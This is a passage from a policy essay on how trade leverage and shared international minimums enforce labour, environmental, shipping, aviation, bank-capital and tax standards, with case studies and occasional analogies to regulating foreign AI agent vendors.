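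That test is very hard to pass because the complaining government has to show how an unpaid wage or an illegal dismissal changed a company's costs, and the company holds the records. Even winning would have achieved little. The agreement capped the fine at $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the money would have gone to labour projects in Guatemala.

The European Union's case against South Korea had nearly the opposite outcome. In their 2011 trade agreement, both sides promised to respect the ILO's core principles and to keep working toward ratifying its fundamental conventions. The EU asked for formal talks in December 2018, and a panel ruled in January 2021. The panel rejected Korea's argument that the labour promises covered only trade-related matters and found that Korean law broke them, for instance by keeping the self-employed and dismissed workers out of unions. It considered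 Korea's efforts toward ratification slow but sufficient.

The EU could not raise tariffs in response, because the agreement only obliges Korea to do its best to follow the panel's advice. Yet Korea had already changed its union law in December 2020, and its parliament approved three ILO conventions in February 2021. The case probably helped, but President Moon Jae-in had promised ratification in his 2017 election campaign. A ruling without a penalty may be enough when a government is already partly willing to comply, but it would have had little effect on the generals in Myanmar.

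Negotiators later changed both designs. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) presumes that a labour violation affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise. The EU decided in 2022 to seek sanctions for serious breaches of core labour principles, and its agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, allows such sanctions.

### Larger quotas for Cambodia

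In 1999 the United States still limited how much clothing each country could sell to Americans. Under a three-year agreement, it offered to reward Cambodia with quota increases of up to 14% a year, on top of ordinary growth, if factories there substantially complied with labour law and core standards. It granted 9% in the first years because it judged the progress incomplete. The two governments later extended the agreement to the end of 2004.

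A shared reward is a weak incentive for any one factory. If 200 factories share a bonus, a factory that mistreats its workers saves the whole cost of treating them properly but barely reduces the bonus. Cambodia dealt with this by letting only factories that accepted ILO inspections export under the quota. The inspectors made unannounced visits, gave each factory time to correct its faults, and then published its name and what it had failed to fix. American officials used the reports in setting the bonus, and foreign buyers used them in choosing suppliers.

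Working conditions improved while the industry grew quickly, though the growth also owed much to cheap labour and to quotas that held back China. Cambodia's bonus existed only because the United States restricted clothing imports. When the worldwide quota system ended on 1 January 2005, any country could sell the United States as much clothing as it liked, and the bonus became worthless.

Both the industry and its standards survived, though many people had expected them to collapse. The government kept inspections compulsory for exporters, and some Western brands wanted suppliers with a decent record. In late 2006, the ILO programme stopped naming factories that broke the rules. The economist Drusilla Brown and three colleagues found that compliance then improved more slowly but did not fall back to where it had started. The programme began naming factories again in 2014. By then inspection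 had failed to protect some basic rights, as when security forces shot dead at least four people during a strike for higher wages that January.

### A penalty for one factory

The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in the USMCA lets the United States act against a single workplace in Mexico. Democrats in Congress insisted on it in 2019, partly because of the Guatemala ruling. It targets "protection contracts", which Mexican employers sign with friendly unions that their workers may never have chosen or even heard of. Mexico promised in the same agreement to let workers vote on their unions and contracts by secret ballot.

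A case can go through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Anyone may send evidence to a US committee led by the trade and labour departments | 30 days for the committee to decide |
| Review | Mexico investigates at the request of the United States, which may leave the duties on the workplace's goods unsettled | 45 days from the request |
| Remediation | The two governments agree what the company must do, such as rehire workers or hold a new vote | 10 days of talks |
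| Panel | If they disagree, three labour experts decide whether the company denied workers their rights | About 115 days in total before penalties |
| Penalty | The workplace loses its low tariff or pays another penalty; repeat offenders may lose the right to sell in the United States | Until the company puts the violation right |

Pressure can begin during the review, before anyone has proved a violation. Customs officers normally calculate the final duty on a shipment and close the account. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) explains that if officers suspend this step, the American buyer does not know what it will owe. The buyer therefore has its own reason to want the dispute resolved quickly.

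One of the first cases, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao that builds pickup trucks, on which the ordinary American tariff was 25%. Somebody had destroyed ballots during a vote on the plant's union contract. Workers held new votes under observation, and in February 2022 they elected an independent union, which won pay rises of 8.5% that year and 10% the next.

The threat was strong at Silao because the plant exported expensive goods that would otherwise face a high tariff. Suppose, with invented figures, that a truck plant sells $2 billion of trucks a year to the United States, and that an independent union would raise its costs by $10 million. Losing its exemption from the 25% tariff would cost $500 million a year, so the company accepts the union. Now suppose a parts factory sells $20 million a year to the United States, where the ordinary tariff is 2.5%, and a union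 would raise its costs by $1 million. Losing the exemption would cost only $500,000, so the owner would rather pay the tariff. Only exclusion from the market or pressure from customers would make the owner accept the union.

Many of the workplaces in the early cases resembled the parts factory. Bown and Claussen note that some exported very little directly, because they sold parts to other plants in Mexico. A company can also leave. VU Manufacturing, which made armrests and other car interior parts, closed its plant in 2023 instead of carrying out the plan the two governments had agreed on. It had been close to bankruptcy before the first petition, so the case may only have hastened the closure, but the workers, who had won a union, lost their jobs.

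### What changed for Mexican workers

Between July 2020 and June 2025 the United States brought 37 cases, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025). In nearly two thirds of the concluded cases, workers dismissed for union activity got their jobs back. Employers usually stop unions from forming by dismissing organisers, so reinstatement is a gain, and it came far sooner than anything the Guatemalan workers received.

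Workers gained lasting bargaining power less often. Mark Anner, a labour rights scholar writing for Brookings (2026), found that workers had gained a new union or a new or revised contract in 11 of the 32 cases concluded by August 2025. Such results have become rarer since 2023. Eight of the contracts, all in the car industry, covered 21,348 workers and raised pay by an average of 8.5% when inflation was 5.5%, a real gain of about 3%.

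By January 2025 the US government had counted 42,000 workers who had benefited through back pay, reinstatement or a free vote, less than 1% of Mexico's more than five million manufacturing workers. Some employers probably behaved better for fear of a case against them. Anner thinks this fear helps explain why workers at a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí organised successfully without a petition. But he finds no effect large enough to show up in wages across the economy, and the gap between Mexican and American pay has not narrowed.

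Two American unions that support the mechanism complain that its effects are too limited. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers said it had "not actually changed the reality" for most workers. Jason Wade of the United Auto Workers wants a minimum wage for the whole industry, because even a thousand cases would raise pay too slowly. Their criticism is fair on wages, but the mechanism's stated purpose is to protect the right to organise. Because it penalises one factory at a time, it could have changed most factories only if fear of the penalty had spread much further than it has.

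These figures also don't show what would have happened without the mechanism. Mexico was introducing new labour courts and compulsory contract votes in the same years, and unions are likely to petition where they already have support. The strongest evidence of an effect comes from individual cases such as Silao, where the company changed its position soon after the US government intervened.

Companies have also learned to settle on easy terms. Half of the 32 concluded cases ended during Mexico's review, and the agreement doesn't make clear whether such a case counts as a first violation when setting the higher penalties for repeat offenders. If it doesn't, a company could repeatedly break the rules and settle without facing those penalties. Common remedies such as staff training and promises of neutrality have sometimes changed nothing.

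### Two panel rulings

Cases run past the timetable when Mexico disputes them. In May 2023 three unions complained that the owner of the San Martín mine in Zacatecas had reopened it during a strike and bargained with a rival group of workers. A panel ruled against the United States on 26 April 2024, more than eleven months later. The strike had begun in 2007, and the panel decided that the old labour law still governed the dispute, so the mechanism did not cover it. The panel did not decide whether the company had violated anyone's rights, though one panellist wrote separately that some of the company's conduct would probably have broken the newer law.

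Kagan (2024), in *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*, thought few later cases would raise the same problem, because fewer disputes go back that far. The United States could prove that ore from this mine competed with American goods only after the mine's owner admitted in a filing that it sold the ore in Mexico. Customs accounts for the mine's exports stayed open for almost eleven months, although the United States lost the case. Imposing penalties before proof is quick, but it also penalizes companies that turn out to have broken no rule the panel can apply.

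The second case concerned Atento, a call centre in the state of Hidalgo. A telephone workers' union complained in December 2023 (Courthouse News, *US complains of worker rights violations at Mexican call center*). By April 2024, Mexico was saying that the company had fixed everything (Spiegelman, 2024, *U.S. seeks second-ever RRM panel to review call center labor dispute*). The USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel disagreed in a ruling on 4 July 2025, about a year and a half after the complaint (*Panel's Final Determination*, 2025). It rejected Mexico's argument that the government's own intervention had been a sufficient remedy, according to *Lessons from the First U.S. Win in a Trade and Labor Dispute* (2025).

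The US Trade Representative's office called this the first successful labour case under any trade agreement (*USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds Denial of Rights*, 2025). That overlooks the EU's partial victory over South Korea, though the EU could not impose a penalty.

Atento is the closest of these cases to an AI agent because a call centre sells a service. Customs officers can't hold up phone calls or delay settling the duty on them, so the quick pressure that worked at Silao was unavailable. A government trying to penalise one foreign vendor of AI agents would have the same difficulty. It would need another measure it could take within weeks, such as barring the vendor from signing up new customers during an investigation.

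### The 2026 review

The USMCA required its three members to decide on 1 July 2026 whether to extend it for another 16 years. The United States declined to renew it "in its current form" (WTAQ, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The agreement and its labour mechanism stay in force until 2036 unless the members replace or end the agreement sooner, and the members must now review it every year. Neuffer's *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review* (2026) reported that the American government would take public comments for the next round until 12 January 2027.

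When the United States left USMCA renewal on hold, an American official said President Trump's primary concern was the trade deficit with Mexico and Canada, according to Xinhua's *U.S. leaves USMCA renewal on hold, remains open to Mexico, Canada talks* (2026). Labour rights were therefore not the main reason. In September, Canadian and Mexican unions asked for the mechanism to cover child labour, forced labour, discrimination and unsafe work, as well as farms and digital platforms. They also said flawed investigations and slow panels had increasingly weakened it (Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026)).

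The United States has continued to use it. On 13 October it asked Mexico to investigate Carolina Performance Fabrics, a maker of car textiles in Guanajuato, after a union accused the company of interfering with workers who were organising. At the same time, about a month after the petition, it suspended the final settlement of duties on the factory's goods, according to IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026).

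But other American tariffs may be weakening the threat by narrowing the gap between what compliant factories and violators pay. The United States now charges duties on many Mexican vehicles and on steel and aluminium, whatever the producer's labour record. In late November President Claudia Sheinbaum hoped for a deal in December that would lower them, according to *The Tariff Reprieve Leaves Factories Waiting* (Barber, 2026). If violators pay a 25% duty, the penalty is 25 percentage points when compliant factories pay nothing, but only 10 points when they already pay 15%.

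### Before and after signature

Individual cases cannot show whether labour clauses usually work, and statistical studies can go wrong if they measure change from the wrong date. Suppose a country scores 50 on labour rights and wants a trade agreement. To win approval abroad, it raises its score to 58 in the two years before it signs, and keeps it there. A researcher who compares the years just before signature with the years after will find no effect, although the prospect of the agreement produced the whole improvement.

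In 2012, the political scientist Moonhawk Kim found that developing countries tended to improve labour rights before they concluded trade agreements with the United States, which can refuse to sign until it is satisfied. In a 2014 study of EU trade agreements, Evgeny Postnikov and Ida Bastiaens instead found that labour rights improved afterwards, which they attributed to continuing dialogue and the involvement of civil society. Neither result proves that trade agreements improve labour rights, because governments that already plan to reform may be more willing to sign, as with ILO conventions.

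Mexico's history supports the idea that the prospect of a trade agreement can itself prompt reform. Mexico promised labour reforms during talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed 12-country trade agreement. Bown and Claussen report that progress stalled when Trump withdrew the United States in 2017. It resumed when access to the American market was again in question, and in May 2019 Mexico passed the labour law that the USMCA required.

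A large country has more leverage before it signs a trade agreement than after. Before signing, it can withhold the entire agreement with little harm to itself. Afterwards, it has to prove a violation to impose a penalty, which is usually smaller and may also hurt its own importers. It therefore makes sense to demand working inspectors and courts before granting access, not just a promise to create them.

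A clause can also do harm. In a 2023 study of 101 developing countries, cited by Bown and Claussen, Ryan Abman and colleagues found that trade agreements without a ban on child labour tended to reduce it, while agreements with a ban were followed by more work and less schooling among older children. A ban may drive children out of export industries into worse jobs, as happened in Bangladesh in the 1990s, and poor families may then need more of their children to work. The finding concerns one kind of clause, but it suggests that judging a clause only by its effects in exporting factories can mislead.

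### Measures that follow the product

A country can apply some rules to goods as they arrive, without the producing country's agreement. Since 1930 the United States has banned imports made with forced labour, though until 2016 it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. For most of that time customs officers rarely enforced the ban, partly because they had to gather evidence from workplaces they could not visit.

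The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of western China, involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. In the first two years, officers stopped more than 9,000 shipments worth over $3 billion for checks, including solar panels, electronics and clothing from other countries that might contain Chinese materials. They released many of these once the importer had traced its supplies. The EU has adopted its own ban, due to apply from December 2027, which covers goods from anywhere but requires authorities to prove the forced labour.

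Such a presumption might suit AI rules when a foreign regulator cannot check compliance. A regulator that cannot inspect a developer's safety tests could keep the developer's agent off the market until the developer supplied convincing evidence. This would work only if honest developers could produce the evidence at reasonable cost. Evidence of compliance is hard to produce in Xinjiang, where independent auditors can no longer work freely.

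The EU's carbon border charge puts a price on the production method instead of banning the goods. It covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European producers already pay for their emissions, so without the charge they could lose sales to foreign rivals that do not. In simplified form, an importer pays for each tonne of goods

emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad).

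Suppose the European carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the producer has already paid €10 per tonne at home. The importer then pays a charge of €140 on a tonne of steel that caused two tonnes of emissions, and €35 on one that caused half a tonne. Importers without verified emissions figures have to use default values, which are set high enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. The charge began to apply in January 2026 and will rise until 2034 as the EU withdraws the free permits it gives its own producers.

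The EU deducts carbon prices paid abroad from its border charge, which gives foreign governments an unusual reason to raise their own standards. If an exporting country increases its carbon price from €10 to €80, its steelmakers pay the same total on what they sell to Europe, but more of the money goes to their own government instead of the EU. Turkey and India have been setting up carbon markets, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The border charge was probably one of several reasons for these changes.

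Both kinds of measure have the weakness that Bradford's non-divisibility condition would predict. A solar company can send panels with traceable materials to the United States and sell the rest elsewhere. A steelmaker can send Europe the output of its cleanest mill and change nothing at its other mills. The goods sold in the regulated market then meet the standard, but conditions in the exporting country change little.

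### The larger market decides

All these penalties depend on a government choosing to impose them. The United States received 56 petitions in the Mexican mechanism's first five years and does not publish its reasons for rejecting some of them. No petition became public until the spring of 2021, ten months after the agreement took effect. Bown and Claussen suggest that the delay may have been due to the pandemic, unfamiliarity with the mechanism, and American unions' reluctance to give Trump a success before the 2020 election.

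The US government can also weaken the mechanism without changing its text. The Solidarity Center, a labour rights group linked to the AFL-CIO, was pivotal in 18 of the first 40 cases. During Trump's second term it lost US funding for two projects in Mexico worth $30 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mexican workers may have less help filing petitions, even if they keep the right to file them.

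Mexico has no comparable power over American employers. It can bring a case against a workplace in the United States only if that workplace is already under an enforced order from the American labour board. Rioux and L'Homme (2026), in *From Linkages to Disconnects*, quote the trade scholar Sandra Polaski, who sees no logic in the higher threshold. Mexico accepted these terms while Trump was threatening to end free trade. Bown and Claussen suggest that it may also have wanted outside enforcement, so that employers could not later talk a Mexican government out of its own reforms. But outside enforcement makes the reforms depend partly on how much an American president cares about them.

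The EU has been selective too. In 2020 it withdrew tariff preferences from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to Europe over political and labour rights, yet it has kept Myanmar's in place. There are humane arguments for sparing Myanmar's clothing workers, but the inconsistency makes it hard for governments to predict the penalty for a violation. Powerful partners can also bargain. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Commission committed to work on more flexibility in its carbon charge, after American complaints about the burden on small firms.

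Enforcement can also turn into a broader trade restriction. In 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs after finding that 60 countries had failed to protect adequately against forced labour, which an attorney described as an expansion of existing trade remedies (Dasgupta, in *USTR Forced Labor Tariff Plan Pushes Trade Recourse Limits*). A tariff on a whole country applies equally to factories that use forced labour and those that don't, so it gives neither a reason to change. It also makes it harder to dismiss the old suspicion that such enforcement is disguised protectionism.

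The United States has the most market power over AI agents and is also home to most of the leading vendors, so it could exclude a foreign agent that fell below its standard and lose little. If Kenya excluded an American agent for the same reason, it would have little hope of getting the vendor to change it. The EU would have a better chance, but it would have to be prepared for the United States to treat the exclusion as a trade dispute.

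## Where common minimum standards have held, and where they have slipped

When only the government of one large market can impose a penalty, the penalty lasts only as long as that government wants it. A minimum shared by many governments may last longer, because no single government has to act alone. Governments have tried shared minimums for ozone-destroying chemicals, ships, airlines, banks and corporate tax. Each time, some firm or country could gain by doing less than the others. The results range from near-complete success to a minimum that exempts the world's largest economy.

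### The ban on CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required its members to cut their production and use of CFCs. Members later replaced the cuts with a ban, which took effect in 1996 in rich countries and in 2010 in the rest. Every member state of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

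A country outside the treaty could have attracted companies that used CFCs from the countries inside it. To prevent this, the treaty restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and members had to stop importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from non-members. These restrictions became a stronger deterrent as more countries joined, because a refrigerator maker that saved 2% of its costs by using CFCs would gain little if it could not sell to most of the world.

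China and India still hesitated, because substitutes cost more and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, such as re-equipping a factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion.

Substitutes also made the ban easier for industry to accept. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell more of its substitutes once a ban removed the cheaper CFCs, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. The treaty is therefore a fairly easy test of whether a minimum standard can survive competition, because some of the most powerful firms had little to gain from breaking it.

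Smaller firms had more to gain. In 2018 scientists at NOAA, the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used in foam, had been rising since about 2012. Countries reported almost no production, but the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. A later study traced about half of the increase to illegal production in eastern China, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*.

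Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* suggests why some foam makers may have used CFCs despite the ban. The supply of HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, was restricted in 2013, and these companies may not have wanted to switch to the next generation of chemicals. If so, tightening one rule made it more profitable to break an older one.

After the Chinese government cracked down, global CFC-11 emissions fell sharply between 2018 and 2019, by about as much as they had risen from 2012 to 2017 (NOAA, 2021). Science News reported that eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop. Some damage is still to come from CFC-11 that has not yet been released. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimated in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11* that by 2019 eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more of this unreleased gas than before 2013, though they thought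 the ozone layer's recovery had probably not been substantially delayed.

The treaty's members imposed no trade penalty on China. Publicity was enough because the government was willing to act against its own firms. But the first published warning came about six years after the increase began, and eastern China's emissions could not explain all of the increase. Members have since begun to extend air monitoring to more regions, according to the University of Bristol.

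### Ships that have to call at a port

A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and that country's law then applies on board. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, mostly for owners based elsewhere. Registries earn fees from each ship, so they have a reason to compete by being lenient. An owner who chooses a lenient registry can save on repairs, safety equipment and crew.

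Shipowners can choose which country's flag to sail under, but they still have to deliver cargo where their customers want it. Since 1982 European maritime authorities, later joined by Canada's, have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships under an agreement called the Paris MoU. Inspectors apply international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions, and can detain a ship until its owner has dealt with serious faults. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* lists nine such regional agreements around the world.

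The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, gives seafarers rights including a written contract, monthly pay and at least ten hours' rest in any 24. Countries that ratify it must treat ships from non-member countries no better than ships from members. If an owner moves a ship to a non-member's register in order to pay the crew late, an inspector in Rotterdam can still ask for the wage records and detain the ship, so the owner gains nothing there by moving it. The United States has not ratified the convention, but its ships face the same rule in European ports.

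According to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), inspectors in its region inspected ships 16,474 times in 2025 and found faults in 60% of inspections. About a fifth of the faults concerned the labour convention. Inspectors detained ships in 688 inspections (4.18%), and the authorities banned ships from their ports 19 times. In the Asia-Pacific region, inspectors inspected about two thirds of the ships that visited in 2025 and detained ships in 1,255 of 35,546 inspections (3.53%).

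The largest open registries do not have the worst records.

| Flag | Paris MoU inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The Paris MoU uses these records to put flags on white, grey and black lists, and ships under badly rated flags can expect more frequent inspections. A registry that accepts bad ships therefore causes delays for its other customers, which gives a large registry a reason to refuse such ships. But the white list is easy to get onto because its formula sets the acceptable detention rate at 7%, so Panama is on it despite a rate well above the average.

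Detention alone may not deter a careless owner. In an invented example, neglecting repairs saves an owner $100,000 a year on a ship that earns $15,000 a day. A six-day detention costs $90,000, and the owner must still pay $100,000 for the repairs. If the chance of detention is 40% a year, the expected loss is $76,000, which is less than the $100,000 saved. Adding a 5% chance of a three-month ban, which would cost $1.35 million if the ship found no other work, raises the expected loss to $143,500 and makes repairing the ship cheaper than neglecting it.

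Compliance looks good on some of the labour rules. In a three-month campaign in 2024, Paris MoU inspectors checked contracts and wages on 3,863 ships and detained only 30 for faults in these areas. But paper records can hide abuses if crew members are too afraid of losing their jobs to contradict them.

Ship detentions in the Paris MoU region rose from 2.99% of inspections in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025. Inspectors pick out risky ships, so better targeting could explain some of the increase, but the Paris MoU treats it as a possible sign of falling standards and has found no single cause. In the Asia-Pacific region, the rate fell from 4.32% in 2023 to 3.53% in 2025, which is evidence against a worldwide decline in standards.

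The more serious threat comes from ships that avoid inspection. Some pass along European coasts without calling at a port. Others fly the flag of a country that never registered them, as Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises* describes. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's members discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent papers and began preparing guidance for inspectors, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris tackles fraudulent certificates*. Port inspection works only on owners who need the inspectors' ports, and an owner carrying sanctioned oil between countries that don't scrutinize such shipments can avoid those ports.

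### Airlines and their home regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards for international flights, but each country supervises its own airlines. A government can save money by employing too few inspectors, and its airlines can then save on training and maintenance.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national regulators since 1999. Its auditors ask hundreds of standard questions, such as whether a country has enough qualified inspectors and whether it investigates accidents independently. ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers and warns other members of serious dangers. It cannot ground an airline, so any penalty has to come from the countries the airline flies to.

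The United States supplies one. A foreign airline needs a permit to fly there, and before issuing it the transport department asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether the airline's home regulator can supervise the airline. The FAA began these assessments in 1992 and has published the results since 1994, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). It places regulators that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and those that fall short in Category 2. The shortfall may be in expertise, staffing, records or inspections, among other areas, as the FAA (2019) explained when it downgraded Malaysia.

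A downgrade hurts airlines that may have done nothing wrong, which gives them a reason to press their government for change. When the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats under their own names on Mexican-operated flights (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021)). But American airlines could still open new routes to Mexico, so Mexican airlines risked losing customers to them.

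Mexico changed its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023. Malaysia, whose airlines had hardly any American flights to protect, took about three years, from November 2019 to October 2022. India hired more inspectors to regain its rating, and did so little more than a year after its downgrade in January 2014. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2 in April 2025. A downgrade seems to work best on governments that have something to lose and the means to employ better inspectors.

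The overall figures may overstate the programme's effect, because they compare different groups of countries. Two thirds of the regulators in the first assessments had deficiencies, while 90% of countries with a rating now pass, which the FAA presents as broad evidence of success. But in 2013 the agency stopped rating countries that had had no flights or shared tickets with the United States for four years and little other contact with it. If 70 of 100 countries pass and the agency drops 20 of the failures, the pass rate rises to 87.5% without any regulator improving. Any real improvement may also be partly due to ICAO's audits. Mexico and India are better evidence that the programme works, because each made specific reforms after a downgrade.

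No foreign government had comparable power over the FAA, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. By then, foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's approval of the design for years.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. Capital costs more than borrowed money, so a bank that holds less can offer cheaper loans than its rivals, but it is more likely to fail. A government that lets its banks hold little capital helps them win business abroad, but a bank failure can damage other countries too.

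In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital rule, and Japan and others had reason to think their banks might have to meet it in New York and London. The following year the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, adopted a minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets. A country can weaken this standard without changing the 8% if its regulator lets banks use their own models to set lower risk weights. A loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50% counts as 50, so the bank needs 4 of capital. If the bank's own model sets the weight at 30%, the bank needs only 2.4.

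After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee raised its minimum requirements for banks in a package called Basel III. In 2012 it began checking whether members' rules matched what they had agreed. Teams of supervisors from other countries compare the texts and publish a grade. In 2014 they found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades. The EU faced no penalty and kept some of the exceptions the assessors had criticised.

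The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce their capital requirements. Members had promised to apply it from January 2023, but the United States, Britain and the EU all missed that date.

American regulators proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised the capital requirements of large banks by 9%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The banks fought the plan, and in March 2026 the regulators replaced it with one that would add 1.6% and cover fewer banks. Combined with other recent rules and proposals, the new plan would cut requirements by 6%. Some of the cut comes from changes to stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve approved those changes by six votes to one in September (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress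 test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). On 1 December it expected to finalise its version of the Basel rules within the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

A country can cut a requirement without breaking the common minimum. The United States used to require its eight most important banking groups to hold capital worth 5% of their total exposures, however safe those were. It now requires 3% plus half of each group's surcharge for global importance, so a group with a 2% surcharge needs 4%. This is the minimum that Basel III sets, and it limited how far the United States cut its own stricter requirement.

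British regulators have postponed most of the package to January 2027, partly because they did not know when the United States would act. They have postponed the rules on using internal models for trading risk to 2028. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has also cut its benchmark for core capital across the banking system from 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets. *Bank of England Capital Rules Eased as Stability Risks Mount* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the committee did this while judging that several shocks had become more likely to hit at once. *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that minor American changes together give banks more reason to use their own models for trading risk, and that the British regulator was finding it hard to match them.

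The EU applied most of the package in January 2025, but its law lets the European Commission relax or postpone the rules on trading risk if other countries depart from the standard. The Commission had already postponed them twice. In June 2026 it postponed them again, for three years from January 2027, to see what the United States and Britain would do (Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026)). The financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said European banks had to be able to "compete on equal terms".

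The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* calls the amendments targeted and time-limited. But Wilkes (2026) had reported in May, in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, that the Commission would start work on permanent changes later that year to keep pace with the United States.

This is more direct evidence that governments follow one another than the labour studies could provide, because the EU's legal text gives foreign competition as the reason. The European Commission explains that banks can easily offer trading services across borders. Each government says it still supports the standard and will apply it once the others do. Banks hold far more capital than they did before 2008, so the minimum has not collapsed, but governments keep postponing the part that constrains trading banks most.

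### The global minimum tax

Countries have long attracted companies with low taxes on profits. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. The agreement works without any country having to change its tax rate, because if one country taxes a group below 15%, other countries can collect the difference.

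Suppose a German group earns 100 in a country called Lowland, which taxes it at 5%. Ignoring some deductions for staff and buildings, the group owes another 10. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* sets out the order in which countries can collect it. Lowland can collect the 10 first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, Germany can, as the home of the parent company. If Germany does not either, other countries where the group operates can.

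The group pays 15% whatever Lowland does, so if Lowland keeps its rate at 5%, it gains nothing and another country collects the remaining 10%. Low-tax countries responded quickly. Ireland introduced a domestic top-up tax in 2024, and Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates began to charge large multinationals 15% in 2025.

The United States, home to many of the largest multinationals, never adopted the rules. In 2025 Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. That June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company, and Congress dropped the tax. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the exemption rests on the argument that American law already taxes these groups' profits robustly enough.

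On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the wider negotiating group accepted the arrangement. RSM reported that other countries could qualify, but only the United States did at that date. American groups no longer face top-up taxes from the parent's country or from third countries for financial years starting in 2026 or later. EY (2026) and Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* point out that these groups still owe domestic top-up taxes where they earn the profit.

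This changes Lowland's choice. Suppose it hosts a German and an American group, each earning 100, and repeals its domestic top-up tax, losing 10 in revenue from each. The German group still pays its 10, now to Germany, but nobody can collect the American group's 10 under the global rules. The United States has its own tax on foreign profits, but it lets companies average low-taxed profits with high-taxed ones, so the American group may keep much of the saving. Lowland can therefore offer American investors a tax advantage again. It will repeal the tax only if the investment it expects is worth more than the revenue it loses, and for many countries it may not be.

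It is too early to tell whether countries will use this opening. Companies' first returns under the rules were due only in June 2026, and they covered profits from before the exemption.

### Which conditions mattered

| Minimum | How others see a breach | Where they can act | Cost of staying outside | Help with costs | United States | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC ban | Air measurements, sometimes years late | Trade in CFCs and products | Loss of trade with members | A fund of billions | Supported it | Held, with one large breach later reversed |
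| Ship standards | Inspection on board | Ports | The same inspections as members | Mostly training | Inspects ships but is outside the labour convention | Mostly held, with growing evasion |
| Airline oversight | Audits of regulators | Flight permits | No new American routes | Some training and advice | Enforces it | Mostly held where airlines want those routes |
| Bank capital | Published rules and peer grades | Licences for foreign banks, rarely used | Little | None of note | Adopted it, then diluted its own plans | Broad minimum held; later parts slipped |
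| Minimum tax | Company tax returns | Any country where the group operates | Others collect the tax | Little | Won an exemption | Weakened within two years of starting |

Five cases cannot show how much each condition contributes, but they can show which ones are dispensable and which are not enough.

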